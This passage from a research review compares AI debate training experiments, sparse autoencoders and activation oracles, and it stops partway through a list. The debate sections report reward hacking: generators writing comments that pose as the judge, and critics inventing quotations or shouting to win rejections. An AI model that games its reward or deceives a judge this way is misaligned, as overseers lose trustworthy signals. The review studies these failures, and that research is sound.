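TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it approves and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 70 of the right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones is 90% accurate, with an MCC of 0.73. If the generator then learns to fool the judge, so that the judge approves 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones, accuracy drops only to 79%, but MCC drops to 0.34.

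Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, MCC was stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling:

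(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling were at the lower bound of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the percentage would rise to about 66%. If the interval extends equally far upwards, the percentage could be as low as about 34%. The two-point gain over the baseline comes from four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledged this was overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

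Comparing peaks also favours the baseline, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. The debate run's stability after its peak is therefore the more useful result. However, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower learning might delay reward hacking even without a critic. Training the baseline at the same reduced rate, until its solutions had changed as much as those in the debate run, would show how much of the stability came from debate.

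### A weaker judge and an extra round

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy and MCC both held up best when the generator could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. With the generator's reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with one critique.

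In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the extra round made no difference, apparently because one critique was already enough to keep the judge's performance stable. With a weaker judge, the extra round did make a difference. The learning-rate objection is also less of a concern here, since both versions of debate trained two roles.

In the transcripts, however, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. When the generator was allowed to reply, it used capital letters and accused the critic of errors. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, but neither debater had learned to argue the way the researchers had hoped.

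### How critics learned to win

The critic in the main experiment had bad habits too. In a blog post about the results, Brown-Cohen and Kenton wrote that it used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". It mixed these superficial attempts to persuade with real gaps it had found in the generator's reasoning.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge. Its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented it, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

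Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. Training can still be useful if the critic is somewhat unfair. Suppose the critic's shouting cuts the judge's approval rate from 90% to 20% for right answers and from 30% to 5% for wrong ones. Right answers still earn four times as much reward. But if the judge rejects everything, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and the generator can't learn from it, which may be why accuracy collapsed when the critic won nearly every time.

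Prompts had little lasting effect on this behaviour. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both kinds ended up arguing the same way. Training also overrode an instruction to the generator to give wrong answers, with or without a critic. How a prompted model debates can therefore be a poor guide to how it will debate after training.

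Another experiment suggests that the judge is part of the problem. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was trained on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to provide a clear signal or too hard to change. If so, making the critic better at mathematics would not be enough to solve the problem.

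### A conflicting result on easier problems

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained debaters in a similar way but got a less reassuring result. The generator became more accurate, and with a weak judge its accuracy fell between that of generators trained without a critic and those trained on true answers. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes the critic first agreed with a solution, then condemned it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

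| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Competition mathematics with room to improve | The two hardest levels of MATH, a standard benchmark |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words |
| Critic's incentive | Always to get the solution rejected | The same |
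| Final turn | Critic, in the main experiment | Critic |
| Generator's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Judge's performance | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell sharply in the longer debates |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to saturation, meaning that the Qwen model could already solve and assess most of the problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

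A plausible explanation is that if 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win only 5% of the time, so a critic rewarded for rejections has to rely mostly on false objections. Saturation also explains why the methods were hard to tell apart when Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model itself as the judge, because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly at the start, which left a critic little to add.

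But saturation can't be the whole explanation for the hacking. Wells and colleagues attributed it to the game's rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and always spoke last. They expected the same behaviour with other models and tasks. The DeepMind team's preliminary runs support this. With stronger models and unsaturated problems, the critic still hacked the judge until the researchers limited its words.

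The rules can't fully explain the difference either, since the main Gemini experiment gave the critic the same incentive and let it speak last. The much tighter word limit and the stronger judge are at least as likely to have caused it. In the Qwen experiment, too, a stronger judge's performance declined more slowly.

The DeepMind explanation is therefore a reasonable criticism of the task but too convenient an account of the hacking. Researchers could test it by repeating the Qwen experiment and changing only the critique length, to a limit of 100 words. If the judge's performance held up, saturation would not have been the main cause. If it still fell, they could keep the limit and switch to harder problems.

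Saturation and the token limit may cast more doubt on the encouraging half of the Qwen result. Accuracy rose in every run, including those without a critic. Some of this rise may reflect a capable model learning to fit its solutions into 768 tokens, which would be little evidence that it learned new mathematics from a weak judge. Each curve also came from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

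### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive. Even the Qwen experiment, which used a fairly small model, cost about $250 a run. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin et al., 2026) replaces training with best-of-N, in which researchers sample several answers and keep the one the judge scores highest. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

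Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the generator, the critic or both chose the best of several attempts. If rank 1 is the lowest score and rank 50 the highest, the probability that best-of-n picks the solution ranked k is

P(k) = (k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ

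With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, and there is an 89% chance that the selected solution is among the top ten. The ranking is reversed for the critic, because its goal is to get the judge to reject the solution.

Choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy on programming questions. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the critic's most effective attacks brought no detectable further gain. On visual puzzles, choosing the judge's favourites raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Optimising the critic made no detectable difference on visual puzzles or formal proofs, and letting the generator reply to the critique lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

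This null result on optimising the critic seems to conflict with the DeepMind team's work, where preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one. Gould and colleagues suggest they may have found no benefit because accuracy was already close to its maximum in some conditions, or because the generator was not under enough pressure to find the prompted critic's weaknesses. With only 28 questions in the main analysis, they also could not rule out a small benefit.

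The second reason is plausible because best-of-N can select only from what the model already produces. A trick that appears once in 10,000 solutions has about a 0.5% chance of appearing among 50. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common and spread it from one problem to others. The DeepMind team trained on a fifth of their problems and found that learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more readily than learning to solve problems correctly. Best-of-N treats each question separately, so experiments that use it cannot detect this carryover.

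If this explanation is right, a prompted critic should become less useful as pressure on the generator increases, and a trained critic should lose less of its usefulness. Training a generator against each kind of critic on the same questions would test this. If the prompted critic did as well over a long run, there would be little reason to accept the extra cost and instability of training a critic.

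### A training run that barely changed the model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models for prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits claims into smaller ones for an estimator to assess. The claims were about QuALITY passages, and stronger language models gave the final verdicts. Most of the work used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained for up to 100 rounds.

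Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample transcript from a slightly larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale", and argue that incentives that work in theory may not be learnable by the usual training methods. But they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as limitations, and say the results should not be taken to refute the protocol.

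The most informative measurement is the prover's KL divergence from the original model, which shows how far its behaviour had moved. The divergence hardly changed. The prover received an update only once every five rounds, from a noisy reward. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Because this prover learned almost nothing, the run can't show what a prover learns when it pursues the protocol's incentives.

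The evidence also doesn't show that the model's size caused the failure. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not improve consistently either, and they had the same noisy rewards and loosely related claims. Guan and Hou suggest first checking that the verdicts are reliable and the smaller claims make sense, then training the estimator on its own. If those steps succeeded and the prover clearly changed but still did not learn to give sound arguments, the result would be evidence against the protocol.

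### Saturated tasks and tasks without answers

Saturation can hide a benefit of debate if the generator has little left to learn, the unaided judge makes few mistakes, or the baseline does not suffer from the reward hacking that debate is supposed to prevent. If a judge is already right 97% of the time, a critic that halves the judge's errors raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, and an experiment would need about 1,500 judgments per arm to detect that reliably.

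Researchers can check all of this without a stronger model by measuring the generator and the judge before training and running the baseline long enough to see whether its accuracy falls. Anyone who blames a null result on saturation should be able to cite such measurements. A harder task is then the right test, although Wells and colleagues had trouble finding datasets with both reliable scores and room for improvement.

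Artificially limiting a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for giving it hard problems. The limit leaves the model room to improve, but the improvement may come from adapting to the limit. The generator in the Gemini experiment had room to improve without such a limit, so its gains are more relevant to real training.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, which allowed the researchers to detect reward hacking. But developers can train directly on known answers. They need debate for work such as open-ended research, where nobody can look up whether a result is right and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.

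Two related methods resemble this case, but neither used a weaker judge to decide between opposing sides on a question without a checkable answer. *RLAC* (2025) trained a generator against an adversarial critic on factual writing and code, but an external check determined whether the critic's objections were valid. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) covered creative writing and research reports, with a critic that helped a small model improve its text and a much larger model as the judge.

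Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend debate training to such tasks, and suggest using a more powerful judge that is not used in training as a substitute for ground truth. That judge might share the training judge's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a small model against its own verdicts raised its pass rate on school mathematics from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. After one round of training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. Researchers using a stronger judge would still need human experts to check a sample of its verdicts, especially on answers from late in training.

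## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

In 2023 nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on the large language models that people use. By mid-2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Others then compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did no better. More capable models would not necessarily change these results, because the simpler methods are applied to the same models and would benefit too.

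### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which complicates the most direct way of studying the network, working out what each neuron responds to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

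One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are present at a time.

Neurons can also mix concepts without superposition. Suppose four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each call for a different next word, and a network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts A's word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both, which is harder to interpret.

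An SAE tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. It computes the strength of each feature i in an activation x as

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction it has learned for that feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

This is the loss function given earlier with one addition, the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Without it, the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

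To see what the penalty does, suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 3 and 4, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest at a strength of 4.5, although the correct value is 5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

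### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues used SAEs to decompose the 512 neurons of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with only one layer. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. They called scaling the method to the most advanced models one of the most important open questions. An SAE with 100 times as many features as a 10,000-neuron layer has neurons would need about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it might take more compute than training the language model itself.

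Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues reported SAEs with up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception. However, about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Gao and colleagues reduced this share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4.

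Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions to measure how much the SAE left out. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. An older measure, whose baseline is a model with those activations set to zero, gives the same SAE a score of 98.2%. Setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

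This work removed the doubt about scale, but it did not overturn a null result, because nobody had tried the method on such models and failed. The success came from better training methods and more computing power, not from the models' greater capability, since Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. The work also left open whether SAEs were more useful than simpler tools.

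### Detecting disguised harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if an SAE finds the concepts a model uses, a classifier based on a few SAE features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar data.

The task was to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The researchers added jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples with four jailbreaks. The final test used 3,850 examples from other sources, with two different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless prompts look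 harmful.

The researchers scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did much worse. Those that used several features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the linear probe did. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

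Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data.

The linear probe scored almost perfectly, so this experiment could not have shown a large benefit from using SAEs. But that doesn't explain why the SAEs did worse than the probe. The probe's success also shows that Gemma's activations contained the information needed to recognise harmful requests, so the model was not too weak for the task.

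Smith and colleagues suggested several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE could perform worse than a simpler method. The SAE may also have missed the relevant concepts or represented them badly, which a better SAE might fix.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. They noticed that one of its features responded to question marks and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have learned this accidental pattern, so some of its success may be due to the SAE.

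### Four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the DeepMind one, so the two are not fully independent.

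The researchers expected SAEs to lose when there was plenty of clean data, so they also tested conditions in which a linear probe might struggle:

- few training examples, from 1,024 down to 2
- unbalanced classes, with as few as 5% of examples in one class
- wrong labels, for up to half of the training examples
- test data that differed from the training data, for example in another language

To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers picked the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. Choosing on validation data avoids the unfair advantage SAEs would have had if the researchers had tried many of them and reported the best test result. Validation data was unreliable for the last two conditions, so for those they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic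 regression, a standard way to train a linear probe.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On test data that differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

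Some apparent successes of SAE probes depended on a weak baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline used only the last token. With a baseline that could also combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

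The same thing happened when they used SAEs to find problems in datasets. One feature led them to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labelled as grammatical. In another dataset, a feature showed that AI-written text was more likely to end with a full stop. Logistic regression could also reveal both problems. The SAE feature kept some advantage on the grammar task, because it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled.

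In a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, but promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a strong baseline. They still found SAEs more convenient for exploring data. They also thought their baseline would miss an accidental pattern if it was only the second or third most relevant in a dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Eight designs are too few to rule out gradual improvement, although there was no sign that newer designs would soon overturn the null result.

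### Comparisons with partly random autoencoders

Both studies tested whether SAEs were useful for classification, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether SAEs find the right features at all. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct total number of features and the correct average number to use at once.

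When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The reconstructions still explained 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally look like a good result.

TopK, the fourth design, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while a related design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. The 7% to 9% figure therefore resulted from the choice of SAE design and doesn't apply to SAEs in general. A weak language model can't explain it, because the experiment didn't involve one.

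On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which one part was random. They fixed either the feature directions or the rules for activating features at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random starting point. The results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Version | Variance explained | Classification accuracy with one feature | Success at editing facts |
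|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions close to a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random activation rules | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test measures whether changing features can alter one fact the model states, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what each feature responded to and use that description to predict when the feature would be active. These predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and about 87% accurate for the best partly random SAE.

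Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Their summary uses whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline came close on every measure. Across three layers from two models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs per version.

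The baselines are also less random than they sound. When the directions or activation rules are fixed, the rest of the SAE still learns. The version with limited movement can also learn a great deal. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with another direction that training favours. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

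The results show that high scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Marks and Nanda on the probing result

After the DeepMind experiment, Nanda and Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, discussed what it had tested. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier using a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect that they would, and that the negative result was more informative about the usefulness of interpretability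 in general than about SAEs.

A simple argument supports his view. An SAE computes its features from the activations, so it cannot add information that the activations lack. It can help a classifier only by making the right pattern easier to find. A classifier with thousands of well-labelled examples may not need that help.

Nanda replied that the probing experiment was only one reason for his change of mind, which also led his team to scale back its work on SAEs. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including some to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Researchers had found flaws in the features, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but the large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had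 failed to find the right concepts.

Marks seems right about what the experiment can show by itself, since Smith and colleagues also thought that a perfect SAE might have lost. Nanda's argument from several failures is a better reason to doubt SAEs, but its strength depends on how independent the failures are. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, points out that the negative results come from tasks in which researchers already know the concept they want. If SAEs are unsuited to such tasks, further failures on them add little evidence beyond the first.

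Marks said a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier uses. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, with a language model ranking eight features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while in the third the classifier seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop in AUROC from moving to unfamiliar data. Three tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the results give little support to the idea that the SAEs would have succeeded with better feature selection.

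*Position* accepts the negative results and argues that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as an unexpected source of bias in a model. Researchers can test this claim by comparing SAEs with other methods of discovery, which can also be strong. In a model-auditing exercise by Marks and his colleagues, semantic search of the training data was a good alternative to SAEs.

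Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where people know what they are looking for but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model that reports what it believes and one that reports what its user believes may give the same answers on every question people can label. A linear probe would then have no examples that distinguish the two. One reader doubted that such cases would arise in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

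### When a stronger model could change the ranking

A stronger model could more easily change the null results about critics than those about SAEs. A better critic can lift the method above its baseline, a judge working without a critic, because that judge gains nothing from the upgrade. When an SAE loses to a linear probe, both methods use the same activations, so both may improve if a larger model represents harmful intent more clearly.

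A larger model changes the ranking only if the SAE gains enough more than the probe to overtake it. Suppose an upgrade raises the SAE's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 and the probe's from 0.90 to 0.96. The gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.06, but the probe is still the better choice. Anyone who expects a larger model to reverse the published results should therefore explain why it would help the SAE that much more.

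Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, so an SAE of fixed size would discard more information as the model grew. A linear probe has no such loss, so the gap between the two methods could widen unless researchers also enlarged the SAE.

The ranking could still change. A larger model, for example, might represent each concept more cleanly, so that one feature would be enough where a smaller model needs many. The difference could resemble that between Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" feature, which worked only in English, and the many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same concept in several languages. If cleaner features closed the gap with linear probes on the same model, the null result would have depended on capability.

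The baseline could also get worse, because a linear probe needs reliable labels, and these may become scarce as models take on work that people find hard to check. In the discussion of the DeepMind result, one commenter similarly said that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs can now answer many questions about why a model behaves as it does, but may not always be enough. If simpler methods become less useful, an SAE might be the best available tool without having become more accurate.

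A stronger model could also help by describing the features more accurately. GPT-4o labelled one feature "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it was in fact a good detector of places in Italy. Better descriptions would make SAEs more useful for exploration, but they would not change the score of a classifier that never uses them. A stronger model could also describe the texts that a linear probe responds to most strongly, and other methods put activations directly into words without a dictionary of features.

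Researchers could test the effect of scale by repeating the same tasks on a family of models that differ mainly in size, with larger SAEs for larger models and equally careful tuning of the baseline. The existing probing studies used models with two to nine billion parameters and were not designed to measure a trend with size. If the gap between SAEs and the baseline steadily narrowed as models grew, that would be evidence that the null result might expire. If both methods improved by the same amount, waiting for a larger model would not help.

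### Whether scale makes networks easier to read

Experiments on vision models offer some evidence about whether concepts become cleaner with scale. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed people images that activated a neuron strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and similar units.

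When the examples were natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which Olah used in his conjecture as an example of a network with clearer concepts. The largest model had about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers made the test harder by choosing images that activated the neuron slightly less extremely.

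Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that, because they studied individual units, they could have missed concepts that a network spreads across many neurons. Larger networks might contain clearer concepts that only a method such as an SAE could find.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested this possibility by using SAE features instead of neurons. It analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision models. Four general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than conventional classifiers of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark tested. Using SAE features removed the main objection to the 2023 study, but the results still did not support the idea that better models are easier to interpret.

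The evidence is somewhat mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, a common type, usually scored lower on its automated measures of interpretability. But vision transformers, a newer type, usually scored lower too. All three studies compared models that differed in design or training as well as size, and language models may behave differently. Still, the studies so far give little reason to expect that larger models will give SAEs the cleaner concepts they would need to outperform linear probes.

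## Language models that explain other models' activations

Some newer interpretability tools are language models, unlike linear probes and sparse autoencoders. They might improve simply because language models do, so null results about them are more likely to expire.

The explaining model is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains, so a single upgrade changes both the explainer and the activations.

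### From GPT-2 neurons to activation oracles

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was active and asked it to explain what the neuron responded to. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and they scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity. Most scores were low. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but fell when the neurons came from a larger model.

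A model smaller than GPT-4 can still be a good explainer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to describe the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. Its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

These explainers read the texts that activate a neuron. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, instead inserts the activations into a language model and trains it to answer questions about them. For example, researchers tell a model to talk like a pirate and record its activations during a conversation. The LatentQA model receives those activations and has to answer a question about the first model's tone.

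Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied data so that they could answer questions unlike those in training. The researcher writes a question with placeholders for the activations. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation h is combined with the activation v from the model under study:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, whose lengths may vary widely, without further adjustment.

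The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, from the LatentQA dataset
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive
- prediction of the tokens just before or after the activations, which made up about 60% of the examples and needs no labels

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when trained on all three kinds of data. With Qwen3-8B, they also tested the effect of variety separately from that of quantity. Training on 400,000 examples of all three kinds gave better results on most measures than training on 400,000 of the first two, and a million examples gave better results still.

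One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, researchers fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. But the Claude oracle's training differed in several ways, and Haiku may have learned the facts differently. These experiments show that more and better data helps, but they did not isolate the effect of a more capable model.

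### The null result of March 2026

Three months later, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on tasks closer to real safety work, mostly with Qwen3-32B. They found 49.4% of the answers vague. A frequent answer, for example, was that a model was "uncertain about its calculations", which is true for almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens.

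Even a correct answer could mislead because of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. Oracles are good at this because most of their training examples involve producing nearby words. Suppose a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and then stops to reconsider. If an oracle describes the model as unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered the phrase and guessed. If it guessed, a researcher could have learned as much by reading the text.

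*Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* had already found that LatentQA and similar methods could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the internals of the model they were supposed to explain.

Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which recovering the text would not help:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.
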